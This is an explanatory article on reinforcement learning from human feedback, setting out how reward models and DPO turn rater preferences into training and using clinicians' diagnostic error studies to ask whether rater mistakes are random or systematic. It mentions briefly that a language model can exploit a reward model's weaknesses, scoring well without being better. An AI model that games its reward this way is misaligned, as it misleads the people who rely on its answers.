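# Structured and random rater error in human feedback for AI: what clinicians' diagnostic errors show

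## How human ratings train AI models, and what counts as a rating error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Chatbot developers use it after a first stage of training, in which a language model learns grammar, facts and habits of speech by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. After this stage, the model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers pay people, called raters, to compare its answers, and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better.

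People who know only part of a subject may give the same wrong answers to the same questions. The usual statistics instead treat raters' mistakes as random errors that average out with enough labels. Researchers can look for patterns of error in medicine, where they can check a student's or junior doctor's diagnosis against a biopsy, a scan or a panel of specialists. Whether those patterns matter for AI depends on how ratings are used to train a model and on what counts as a rating error.

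Developers now train AI models on other signals as well as human ratings. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes training on labels from an AI model instead of a person, and on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct. Open-ended medical questions usually have no automatic check. For such tasks, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the dominant forms of supervision are pairwise preferences and rubrics, which are written marking criteria. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback and disclose little about how they run it.

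### One label's path through training

Suppose a 22-year-old has a pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. The user tells a chatbot about a sharp pain on one side of the chest since that morning, and breathlessness on the stairs. The language model produces two answers. Answer A calmly explains that a strained muscle is the most likely cause and suggests rest and a painkiller. Answer B warns that the symptoms fit a pneumothorax and tells the user to get a chest X-ray the same day. A rater with no medical training reads both and picks A.

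*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard way to use that choice to change a model. The paper covers InstructGPT, an OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then compared the model's own answers, and the team used those comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as the answer's score. Finally, in the reinforcement learning step, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and the team adjusted it toward answers with high scores. This step used no human labels, so the raters' opinions reached the language model only through the reward model.

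So when a rater chooses A, the first effect is to raise A's score relative to B's. The choice also affects scores for answers to other prompts. In the simplest version given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a score is a weighted sum of features of the text, and the labels set the weights. If calm reassurance is one of the features that separate A from B, calm answers about headaches will also score slightly higher.

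One misjudgement can also produce several wrong labels. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the team split every ranking into all its pairs, up to 36 of them. A rater who ranked one wrong answer above eight sound ones would have added eight mistaken preference labels. Because the comparisons within a ranking were so strongly correlated, the reward model overfit when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as separate data points. They processed each ranking as one unit instead.

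### Turning choices into scores

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write rA and rB for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

This is the logistic function of the score gap. Equal scores give a coin toss, and the probability climbs toward 1 as A pulls ahead:

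| Score gap, rA − rB | Chance that a rater prefers A | Push on the gap when a rater picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last column follows from the training rule, which adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The push from each label equals one minus the probability that the reward model had given to that choice, so a label that confirms a gap of 3 barely changes the scores. Mistaken labels push hardest where the reward model had the order right. For example, if the model correctly scores B 3 points above A and the rater picks A, the push is 0.95.

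The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate scores from votes. If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores, based on that pair alone, is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Only the gap has meaning, because adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability that a rater chooses A. The formula has no separate term for rater error, so the 27 votes for B count as evidence that the two answers are close in quality, even if the answers are not close.

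### Training the language model on the scores

In the final step, developers maximize the average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the language model can drift into answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses, scoring well without being better.

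*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the best solution to this trade-off, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β). The odds of A over B therefore grow by a factor of exp((rA − rB)/β). Suppose the model began by giving A and B equally often, and 73% of raters preferred A, for a score gap of 1. With β at 1, the odds become 2.7 to 1, which matches the raters' split. Lowering β weakens the penalty, so the odds rise to 7.4 to 1 at 0.5 and about 22,000 to 1 at 0.1, where the model almost always chooses A over B even though only 73% of raters preferred it.

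Rafailov and colleagues write that a language model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half its replies. Preference training is meant to prevent this. But if the raters are evenly split, the reward gap between the two answers is zero, and training leaves their relative odds unchanged. If most of the raters hold the misconception, training favours it.

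Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for an answer's score gives β times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers share the prompt, so this term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry formula can be written using the language model's own probabilities. Developers can then train the language model directly on the preference labels. In our example, DPO raises A's probability relative to B's, and as before, the adjustment is larger when the label contradicts the order the model already had. The DPO paper notes that this is equivalent to fitting a Bradley-Terry model in other variables, and it does not correct wrong labels.

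### Error and disagreement

A rating error is a departure from a reference standard, which is independent evidence of the right answer, such as a biopsy result or an expert panel's verdict. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish two situations that machine-learning research tends to lump together as noise. In the first, each item has one true label for everybody, and a recorded label is that truth plus some error. In the second, the true label may differ from person to person, as when people judge whether a remark is hateful, so two people can disagree without either having made a mistake.

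The missed pneumothorax belongs to the first situation, because imaging shows whether there is air in the chest regardless of how raters vote. If all 40 raters on a project had preferred the pulled muscle diagnosis, they would have agreed perfectly and all been wrong. Agreement between raters therefore cannot serve as the reference standard. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but this doesn't show how often they were right.

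Suppose two answers both tell the user to get an X-ray that day, but one opens with a few words of sympathy and the other goes straight to the instruction. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the sympathetic answer, the other 40 haven't made an error, because the choice is a matter of taste, unless some of them pressed the wrong key. The developer still has to decide whose taste to follow, but better medical evidence won't settle that.

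Preference labels often mix judgments of fact with matters of taste. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, someone asks a chatbot who the president of South Africa is. One answer is simply "Jacob Zuma". The preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, and advises checking a recent source. The rater may have known the right name or just liked the fuller, more careful reply, and the label would be the same either way. Our chest-pain rater also chose by style, but the calmer answer they preferred had the wrong diagnosis.

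A rater who picks the more pleasant of two answers when the other is better for the user has made an error if the question was which answer is better for the user. The same choice may be accurate if the question was which answer is more pleasant to read. Training treats the label as a judgment of which answer is better for the user. Instructions to raters can make errors harder to define. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same choice could be acceptable in one phase and a mistake in the other.

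Even in medicine, some disagreements are about values. Doctors who accept the same facts can differ on how many needless X-rays are worth doing to catch one pneumothorax early. Reference standards are also fallible, so error rates measured against them can be wrong. A plain X-ray can miss a small pneumothorax that a CT scan would reveal, and members of an expert panel can disagree.

### Why compare raters with clinicians

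Nobody establishes the right answer for most of what raters judge. In medicine, a scan, an operation or the later course of the illness often shows what the correct diagnosis was. Researchers can then give the same case to any number of people and record who gets it wrong and how.

Clinicians can also be grouped by expertise, because a third-year medical student, a doctor in the first year after graduation and a specialist have passed through known stages of training. Researchers can therefore see which mistakes fade with experience. A developer may know little about its raters' expertise beyond the result of a screening test. Expertise also helps people check AI output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives the example of physicians, who are better placed to notice a system's incorrect diagnosis if they have substantial expertise in the disease. Chew and colleagues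 use a similar example to illustrate a stable difference between raters. Two imaginary raters judge the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures, and the one without the medical knowledge marks it false both times.

Clinicians and raters do different tasks, which weakens the comparison between them. A clinician has to come up with a diagnosis, whereas a rater chooses between two finished texts, one of which may already contain the correct answer. Recognizing an answer might be easier than producing it, but it might also be harder, because a fluent wrong answer can be appealing in a way that a list of symptoms is not. Finding out which is true requires evidence from raters themselves.

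### The UK AI Security Institute's version of the problem

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, treats systematic rater error as an open research problem in the "Systematic human error" entry of *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda. The entry lists reasons people might introduce such error into training, including idiosyncratic priors (what a person believed before looking), limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. UK AISI asks how developers could design the rating process so that the model's outputs are good despite these errors.

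UK AISI's agenda concerns an AI model that produces text, code or actions. Someone could in theory establish how good these outputs are, even if it isn't apparent at the time, so the problem excludes matters of pure taste. One or more raters state their preferences, and perhaps how confident they are, and developers use the preferences to train the model. UK AISI also assumes that the model has more expertise, or more knowledge of the particular field, than the raters and any AI assistants helping them.

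That last assumption makes the problem much harder, because no rater on the project can simply check the answer. If raters knew more than the model, a developer worried about errors could ask them to look again or hire a few of the better ones. The institute's example is code that human judges must assess although they cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. It therefore asks how to get more out of raters who don't know the answer, including whether to weight labels by the rater's confidence, whether to let raters confer, and whether more time helps. It also notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness without being experts themselves, and asks whether AI answers carry similar signals. Our rater relied on a signal like these, and it favored the wrong answer.

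The assumption that a model knows the right answer when its rater does not would have fitted few tasks in 2022. InstructGPT still made up facts and missed false premises in questions, errors that an attentive layperson could often catch. By 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at UK AISI and several universities could cite competition mathematics and coding as fields where AI systems increasingly exceed human performance, in their workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. Rater error can also occur without this assumption, since a rater can prefer the wrong answer about a collapsed lung whether or not the model has any reliable grasp of chest medicine. If the assumption holds, however, the model could have given the right answer, and the preference labels train it to give the wrong one more often.

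The institute's researchers also distinguish mistakes from values. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, with separate entries for biased judgement, for checking that requires more expertise than the rater has, and for plural and contested values. The workshop proposal asks what human feedback signals measure, and criticises how rarely the psychology of judgement, which has studied systematic distortions for decades, has been applied to people rating open-ended text. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from a £27 million programme for the wider field of making AI systems behave as people intend. The programme supports cognitive science, among other disciplines.

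## What diagnostic errors less experienced clinicians make, and how often

A medical student who mistakes a collapsed lung for a pulled muscle may never have learned the signs, or may have known them but misread the X-ray or stopped looking once a pulled muscle seemed to explain the pain. The diagnosis is the same in each case, so researchers have to examine how the student reached it to find out what went wrong. They sort errors by cause, or by the step of the diagnosis at which the error happened.

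### Sorting errors by cause

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, who are specialists in adult medicine. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, and 33 patients died. The team read the records, interviewed the doctors where possible, and divided the contributing factors into no-fault, system-related and cognitive. Several later studies use this scheme.

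A no-fault error happens when the illness itself hides the diagnosis. *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012) describes a case in which doctors missed a patient's pancreatitis because the symptoms were atypical. A system-related error comes from the way a hospital or clinic works. *Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (Schiff, Hasan and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of two patients with the same name whose blood results got swapped because nurses had labelled the samples badly.

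Cognitive errors lie in the clinician's own knowledge or reasoning, and Graber's team divided them further. Faulty knowledge means the clinician doesn't know enough about the condition. In one of the team's examples, reprinted in *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* (Tausendfreund, Braun and Schmidmaier, 2022), staff had never heard of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection of the genital area. Faulty data gathering means the clinician doesn't collect the necessary information. In one of the Dutch cases Zwaan's team reviewed, a doctor didn't check the pressure in the neck veins, among other signs, and so recognized heart failure late.

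In faulty synthesis, the clinician has the information but draws the wrong conclusion. Sometimes the clinician processes the information incorrectly, as when one doctor diagnosed sepsis from a high white-cell count, although the count was stable and the patient had a bone marrow disease. Another form, faulty context generation, means overlooking a relevant part of the patient's situation. In one case, doctors missed a perforated ulcer in a patient who had chest pain and blood tests that pointed to a heart attack. Synthesis can also fail at the checking stage. In premature closure, the clinician stops considering alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. For example, a doctor attributed a patient's pain after a car crash to muscles and bones, but the patient had a ruptured spleen.

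Most of the 100 errors had several causes. Seven had only no-fault causes, and in the other 93 Graber and colleagues counted 548 system-related or cognitive factors, nearly six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors and system-related factors to 65%. According to *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, only 28% were purely cognitive and 19% purely system-related. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty knowledge was uncommon, making up 4% of the cognitive factors according to *Effects of a 60-Minute Lecture About Diagnostic Errors for Medical Students* (Yamashita, Tago and colleagues, 2024).

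Cognitive errors are the diagnostic errors most likely to have a counterpart in preference labels, because a rater comparing two chatbot answers cannot make errors such as mixing up blood samples.

### Sorting errors by step

Schiff and colleagues used a different scheme, the Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) taxonomy. It records where in the process the diagnosis went wrong, and then what happened there. The previous section's patient, a 22-year-old with a collapsed lung, could come to grief at any of its seven steps:

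| Step | How the collapsed lung could go unrecognized |
|---|---|
| Access and presentation | The patient waits three days before seeing anyone |
| History | The doctor doesn't ask whether the pain began suddenly |
| Physical examination | The doctor listens to only one side of the chest |
| Tests | Nobody orders an X-ray, or a radiologist misreads it |
| Assessment | The doctor never considers a collapsed lung, or gives a pulled muscle too much weight |
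| Referral and consultation | The doctor waits too long to ask a specialist |
| Follow-up | The doctor sends the patient home and nobody checks again |

Schiff's team asked American doctors to describe up to three diagnostic errors they had made or seen, and analysed 583 of them. Of these, 44% were in testing, 32% in assessment, 10% in history taking, 10% in physical examination and 3% in referral. The most common specific failure, at 19%, was not considering the right diagnosis or considering it late. In one such case, a doctor assumed that a patient with colon cancer was bleeding from hemorrhoids.

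In real cases, it can be hard to tell which step of diagnosis went wrong. One junior doctor checked the hormone levels of a patient with a lump in the thyroid and, when they came back normal, did nothing more. The lump was cancer, and the doctor should have ordered a biopsy. Schiff and colleagues classified this as a testing error, but the doctor may have skipped the biopsy because cancer hadn't come to mind, which would make it an assessment error. They acknowledge that the two categories overlap. When two investigators independently classified 60 of the cases, their kappa was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

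Harada, Miyagami and colleagues (2021) applied the same taxonomy to less experienced doctors in *Analysis of diagnostic error cases among Japanese residents*. They asked 33 residents at one hospital, all in their first or second year after graduation, to recall the diagnostic error they remembered best. In one case, a resident diagnosed constipation in a patient with an inflamed gallbladder. Of the residents, 78% said they had failed to consider the right diagnosis or had considered it late, 77% said they had taken or interpreted the history wrongly, and 71% said they had misinterpreted the physical examination.

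These percentages are much higher than Schiff's because the residents could tick as many causes as they liked, whereas Schiff's team gave each case one main cause. The residents were also judging their own errors, just after a short lecture on cognitive bias, and 26 of the 33 errors came from the emergency department. Still, the survey suggests that junior doctors trace their memorable errors mostly to how they talked to the patient, examined them and thought about the findings. Harada and colleagues suspect that Japanese medical schools teach too little reasoning from history and examination, though they note that the change in survey method could also explain why their results differ from the American ones.

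### Eighty-eight students and eight breathless patients

Memories and hospital records leave out most of what a clinician was thinking. For *Diagnostic errors by medical students* (2017), Braun, Zwaan and colleagues instead observed errors as they happened. In June 2016, 88 fourth- and fifth-year students from two Munich medical schools worked through eight simulated patients on a computer, all of whom mainly complained of breathlessness. The students had averaged about 15 weeks in clinical placements. Braun based the cases on real ones, five doctors reviewed them, and ten other students tested them beforehand.

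Each patient had 12 screens of information, covering the history, the physical examination and ten technical tests, among them a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and a lung function test. The students chose which screens to open, in what order and how often, and the software logged each visit. They then typed a diagnosis and explained how they had reached it. Nobody told them whether they were right. Of the 704 diagnoses, 304 (43%) were wrong when judged against an expert solution.

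Braun read the explanations and gave each error a single cause, using categories adapted from Graber's. A second person coded 11% of the explanations, with close agreement (kappa 0.86). Braun's team had no separate category for faulty data gathering. When a student skipped an important test, they looked for the reason, with help from the software log. For example, a student might never open the lung function test of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. If the student didn't know that COPD requires this test, the cause was a lack of knowledge. If the student knew this but didn't see that it mattered for this patient, the cause was faulty context generation. If the student had already settled on another diagnosis, the cause was premature closure.

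Inadequate diagnostic skills were the most common problem, accounting for 24% of errors, mostly failures to read a test correctly. One student with the collapsed-lung case wrote that there was "no hint for pneumothorax or pneumonia" and diagnosed a viral infection. Inadequate knowledge came second at 16%. One student noticed that a blood culture had grown acid-resistant rods, a sign of tuberculosis, but couldn't remember which germ they indicated. Faulty context generation accounted for 15%. For example, one student saw breathlessness and signs of inflammation, diagnosed a virus and overlooked the evidence of COPD.

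Premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis without considering alternatives, made up only 10% of errors. In one example, a student concluded from a patient's youth, risk factors and sudden symptoms that the patient had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and considered nothing else, but the patient was hyperventilating. The leading cause of error varied a good deal from case to case.

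Skills errors are the largest of these categories but may be the least relevant to raters, because few people who compare chatbot answers have to read an X-ray. Of the other errors, missing knowledge and faulty context generation each account for about a fifth.

### How the causes differ among experienced doctors

Students and experienced doctors seem to make errors for different reasons. Gaps in knowledge and skills together caused 41% of the students' errors, while Graber's internists rarely lacked knowledge and most often erred through premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early. Braun and colleagues suggest that premature closure becomes more prominent with expertise because other causes become less common.

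The two studies counted causes of error differently, though. Graber's team could list many factors for one case, while Braun's chose one. Braun's team also grouped faulty perception with faulty skills, whereas Graber's listed it separately from lack of knowledge, so the same misread X-ray could fall under a different heading in each study. Braun's team also had a written explanation for every diagnosis. Braun's team points out that Graber's records may not have been detailed enough to show a gap in knowledge, in which case reviewers could have attributed the error to premature closure.

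Gandhi, Kachalia and colleagues (2006), in *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, studied 181 diagnostic errors from closed malpractice claims over outpatient care. Gaps in knowledge contributed to 48% of them and failures of judgment to 79%. The figure for knowledge was much lower in Graber's study, where Yamashita and colleagues put it at 3% of all the factors. That would be about 16 of the 548, so at most about 16 of the 100 cases involved missing knowledge. Some of the difference between 16% and 48% may come from the kinds of cases that end in a lawsuit, but reviewers' ideas of what counts as a knowledge gap probably matter too.

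*Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (Frey, Braun and colleagues, 2023) allows a fairer comparison because it applied Braun's coding to qualified doctors. The researchers gave five simulated patients with hormonal disorders to 24 physicians from Germany, the United States and elsewhere. They excluded hormone specialists because they wanted to see many errors. The physicians got 52 of 111 diagnoses (47%) wrong.

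| Main cause of the error | Students, 304 errors (Braun and colleagues) | Physicians, 52 errors (Frey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate skills, such as misreading a test | 24% | 2% |
| Inadequate knowledge | 16% | 15% |
| Faulty context generation | 15% | 21% |
| Faulty triggering (an inappropriate conclusion from a finding) | 12% | 12% |
| Misidentification (mistaking one disease for another) | 10% | 23% |
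| Premature closure | 10% | 17% |
| Giving a finding too much or too little weight | 9% | 10% |
| No diagnosis at all | 3% | Not used |

The biggest difference between the students and the physicians is in skills. Lack of knowledge hardly changes, even though we might expect it to fall with training. This may be because the physicians were working outside their specialty, and many had probably seen few patients with some of these diseases. Premature closure makes up a larger share of the physicians' errors, but that share is only nine errors, so the difference could be due to chance. The two groups also diagnosed different cases, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the disease.

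### The same cases at different levels of training

Researchers can separate the two by giving identical cases to people with different amounts of training. Tausendfreund and colleagues did this with cases of confirmed or suspected osteoporosis. Nineteen students misdiagnosed 34% of their cases, and 23 physicians misdiagnosed 33%. Their treatment errors also had nearly the same causes, with faulty knowledge accounting for 38% of the students' errors and 35% of the physicians'.

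Experience apparently made no difference, but the study design favoured the students. Participants first watched a 20-minute video on diagnosing and treating osteoporosis and received a booklet with the main facts. German guidelines set out the decisions in some detail, so a student who had just learned them could do as well as a doctor who had last read them years ago. The physicians also completed fewer than three cases each on average, while every student completed ten.

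For electrocardiograms, training makes a clear difference. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a systematic review of 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants:

| Level of training | Average share of electrocardiograms read correctly |
|---|---|
| Medical students | 42% |
| Residents | 56% |
| Practising physicians | 69% |
| Cardiologists and cardiology fellows | 75% |

These averages combine studies that used different tracings, so some groups may have had harder tests than others. Smaller experiments avoid this problem by giving everyone the same tracings. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* (Amani-Beni, Darouei and colleagues, 2025) describes several that also tracked readers' eye movements. One gave 16 tracings to ten final-year students and ten senior emergency physicians. Another gave ten tracings, for 30 seconds each, to 63 people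 ranging from junior medical students to senior cardiologists. Across the 19 studies in the review, experts were faster and more accurate. They looked early at the parts of the tracing that mattered most for the diagnosis, while novices' eyes wandered.

The difference may be that doctors learn to read tracings by seeing many of them, while anyone can memorize most of a treatment guideline in an afternoon. If so, the value of hiring raters with more expertise would depend on which ability the rating task requires. Even with their expertise, the cardiologists misread a quarter of the tracings.

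### Error rates on test cases and in real patients

In Braun's study, 43% of answers were wrong, but that figure depends on which eight cases the researchers chose. Only 3 of the 88 students missed a narrowed heart valve, while 72 missed a disorder of heart rhythm. *Assessment of the competence in electrocardiographic interpretation among Arabic resident doctors* reported an error rate of 58% for complete heart block and 8% for heart attacks. Frey's team tried out ten cases and kept the five that had produced the most errors.

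The mix of cases can greatly change the error rate. Suppose that students misdiagnose a common illness 5% of the time and a rare one 80% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both, they would get 42.5% wrong. In a clinic where 95 of every 100 patients have the common illness and the rest have the rare one, the same students would be wrong about 9% of the time, with no change in their ability.

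Zwaan and colleagues measured errors in real patients with breathlessness, the same complaint that Braun used. Four experienced internists reviewed the records of 247 patients in five Dutch hospitals, where 72 supervised residents had been in charge of treatment. The internists judged that a diagnosis had been wrong, missed or unduly delayed in 34 patients (13.8%), less than a third of the rate among Braun's students.

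Part of the difference comes from the mix of diseases. Nearly two thirds of the Dutch patients had heart failure, pneumonia, or a group of airway diseases that included COPD and asthma. Of the eight cases Braun's students saw, one was COPD and none was heart failure or pneumonia. The others included tuberculosis, a collapsed lung and kidney failure. The residents also had more training than the students and could ask a supervisor. Half of their patients stayed in hospital for ten days or longer, which gave the doctors time to revise their diagnoses.

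The 13.8% is an estimate. The reviewers included errors that were only probable, and they may have missed others because some patients' final diagnoses remained uncertain. When two reviewers read the same 25 records, in 84% of cases they agreed on whether the diagnosis was correct (kappa 0.51).

Estimates for other groups of patients vary widely:

- Yamashita and colleagues cite a rate of 3.9% among primary care patients in Japan.
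- Autopsy studies over several decades give 10% to 15%, according to Schiff and colleagues. These cover only patients who died and whose bodies somebody chose to examine.
- *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* gives a range of 5% to 20% from autopsies and expert opinion. Doctors miss about 2% of heart attacks but 62% of spinal abscesses.

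The last two figures are shares of the people who have the disease. A doctor could miss most spinal abscesses and still have a low overall error rate, because so few patients have one.

A rater's flip rate, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the correct one, also depends on how difficult the questions are. A rate measured only on difficult medical questions will overstate the proportion of wrong labels in a dataset of mostly easy questions. The overall rate in such a dataset may be low even if the raters are wrong about most of the difficult questions.

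A cause's share of errors differs from how often it leads to a wrong diagnosis. Braun's team attribute 24% of the wrong diagnoses to inadequate skills, which is about 11% of all 704 diagnoses. A cause's share can rise even if the errors it produces become no more common. If doctors learned enough to avoid every knowledge error but otherwise made the same mistakes, premature closure would account for a larger share of the remaining errors. In the two simulations, premature closure led to wrong answers in 4% of all the students' diagnoses and 8% of the physicians', so it was also more frequent among the physicians in absolute terms, though on cases chosen for their difficulty.

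### Bias or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about what causes cognitive errors. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, attributes a considerable part of diagnostic error to biases, or predictable distortions in thinking. UCSF CODEX's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* describes several that could mislead even a doctor who knows the relevant medicine. With availability bias, doctors favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, often because they have seen a recent case. With anchoring, they give too much weight to an early piece of information and stick to it when new findings point elsewhere. With confirmation bias, they seek or interpret evidence in ways that support what they already believe. UCSF CODEX also lists premature closure as a bias.

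Geoffrey Norman, who studies medical education at McMaster University, thinks that missing knowledge explains much of what others call bias. As Braun and colleagues describe his argument, a doctor who knows few diseases that fit the symptoms has few alternatives to consider, and so stops early. A reviewer records this as "premature closure", but a doctor who knew more would have kept looking.

Graber's results support Croskerry, since premature closure was the most common problem and lack of knowledge was rare. *Does inappropriate selectivity in information use relate to diagnostic errors* also supports Croskerry, reporting that failure to consider all the available information or all the possible diagnoses contributed heavily to errors in breathless patients. Experimenters can also produce availability bias by showing doctors a similar-looking case beforehand. These experiments show that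 the bias exists, but they provide little evidence of how many errors it causes in ordinary practice.

The electrocardiogram studies fit Norman's account better. If hasty, intuitive thinking were the main source of error, fast readers should be wrong more often, but the experts were both faster and more accurate. Frey and colleagues' findings also point towards gaps in knowledge, because the physicians worked in much the same way whether they were right or wrong. They did spend longer on test results in the cases they got right (a median of 250 seconds against 199), which could mean that care prevents errors or that physicians look longer at results they understand.

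Zwaan's Dutch study shows how hard it is to decide between the two explanations. After the record review, she interviewed residents about the faults in their reasoning and sorted 476 of these by cause. The largest group, 58%, were "mistakes", in which the doctor acted deliberately but didn't realize the action was wrong. About a quarter were slips or lapses, such as ticking the wrong box on a form or forgetting a test. Norman takes the mistakes as evidence of inadequate knowledge, and some clearly were. One resident relied on a sputum test although the patient had already received antibiotics, which made the test unreliable. The resident explained that they had just started working as a doctor and didn't know that yet. Another didn't test for a pulmonary embolism because they already had a likely diagnosis. Zwaan also classed this as a mistake, but it looks a lot like premature closure.

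Reviewers also see more bias when the outcome suggests that the diagnosis was wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight case histories and pick out the biases from a list. The ending implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also couldn't agree on which biases were present. Kappa for individual biases ranged from 0 to 0.044, barely better than chance.

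Hindsight is a serious problem for Graber's scheme, because the reviewers knew that all 100 cases were errors. It especially affects judgments of premature closure, since any doctor who settles on a diagnosis stops looking at some point, and reviewers can tell that it was too soon only from the outcome. The reviewers of Gandhi's malpractice claims knew how the lawsuits had ended, so their 48% figure for missing knowledge is open to a similar doubt.

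Braun's causes are somewhat better supported. The students wrote their explanations before anyone told them the answer, so hindsight couldn't affect them. It could still affect the people who coded the explanations, because they knew that each diagnosis was wrong. Their high agreement shows that two members of one team applied the definitions consistently, but they might have consistently confused missing knowledge with premature closure. They didn't code the reasoning behind the 400 correct diagnoses, so we don't know how many students also stopped early and happened to be right. This sort of luck was common in the Dutch hospitals, where nearly half the patients had at least one fault in their diagnostic work-up but neither a diagnostic error nor any harm.

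The counts of wrong diagnoses in the simulations don't depend on any of this, because they come from comparing each diagnosis with an expert solution. But that comparison can be too strict. Many of the physicians in Frey's study recognized Cushing's syndrome, an excess of the hormone cortisol, but didn't identify the lung tumour that was causing it. They scored zero, although in practice they would probably have sent the patient to the right specialist.

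For preference labels, which wrong answers people give matters more than why they give them. Many of Braun's students made the same wrong diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, after reading that a patient took an oral contraceptive, which raises the risk of blood clots. Some may have stopped considering other diagnoses once they saw that clue, and others may have known too little about the alternatives.

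## When an error is structured: dependence on the case, direction and sharing between raters

Clues other than the oral contraceptive also misled the students whom Braun and colleagues tested. Some read that a patient smoked and diagnosed lung cancer, although the test results didn't support it. "Systematic", the word most people would use for these errors, has several meanings. It can mean that an error happens far more often on some patients than on others, that it leans towards one kind of diagnosis, or that many people make the same error. An error can have any one of these properties without the other two. The difference matters in practice because asking more people, for example, removes some errors and makes others worse.

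### How to test for each property

An error is case-dependent if it is more likely on some cases than on others. Researchers can test for this by giving the same people several cases and counting the wrong answers on each. If the case makes no difference, the counts will vary only by chance, like the number of heads in repeated runs of 88 coin tosses.

Errors are directional if they favour one kind of answer. Where diagnoses range from mild to severe, researchers can count how many wrong answers are too mild and how many are too severe. Roughly equal numbers would mean the errors are not directional.

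An error is shared if many people make it on the same case and in the same direction. Researchers can test for shared errors by combining the answers of larger and larger groups. Other errors become rarer as the group grows, but shared errors persist or become more common.

These imaginary examples each have only one of the properties:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Case-dependent | On easy questions 5 of 100 raters are wrong, and on hard ones 40. They choose a wrong answer that is too alarming as often as one that is too calm. A majority vote gets every question right. |
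| Directional | Every biopsy shows a moderate abnormality. On each one, 20 of 100 pathologists are wrong, and all 20 call it mild. A majority vote gets every biopsy right. |
| Shared | Every question in a quiz is about a popular misconception, and 70 of 100 people get each one wrong. Half of the misconceptions exaggerate a danger and half play it down. A majority vote gets every question wrong. |

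The quiz is artificial because its author picked only questions that fool people. Raters who are right on most cases can share an error on some cases but not all, so their shared errors also depend on the case.

Direction is harder to detect when raters compare two answers, because each pair contains only one wrong answer, so researchers have to compare error rates across different pairs. Suppose raters choose wrongly in 30% of the pairs where the calm answer is wrong, but in only 10% of the pairs where the alarming answer is wrong. If the two sets of pairs are otherwise equally difficult, the raters lean towards calm answers. Their error rate also depends on the case, since it is three times as high when the calm answer is wrong.

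### Some cases attract far more errors

All 88 of the Munich students diagnosed the same eight patients, so their errors can be counted case by case:

| Correct diagnosis | Students who were wrong | Share of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| AV-node re-entry tachycardia (a rapid heart rhythm) | 72 | 82% |
| Tuberculosis | 51 | 58% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 45 | 51% |
| Hyperventilation | 43 | 49% |
| Uremia (waste building up in the blood as the kidneys fail) | 33 | 38% |
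| COPD | 32 | 36% |
| Myocarditis (inflamed heart muscle) | 28 | 32% |
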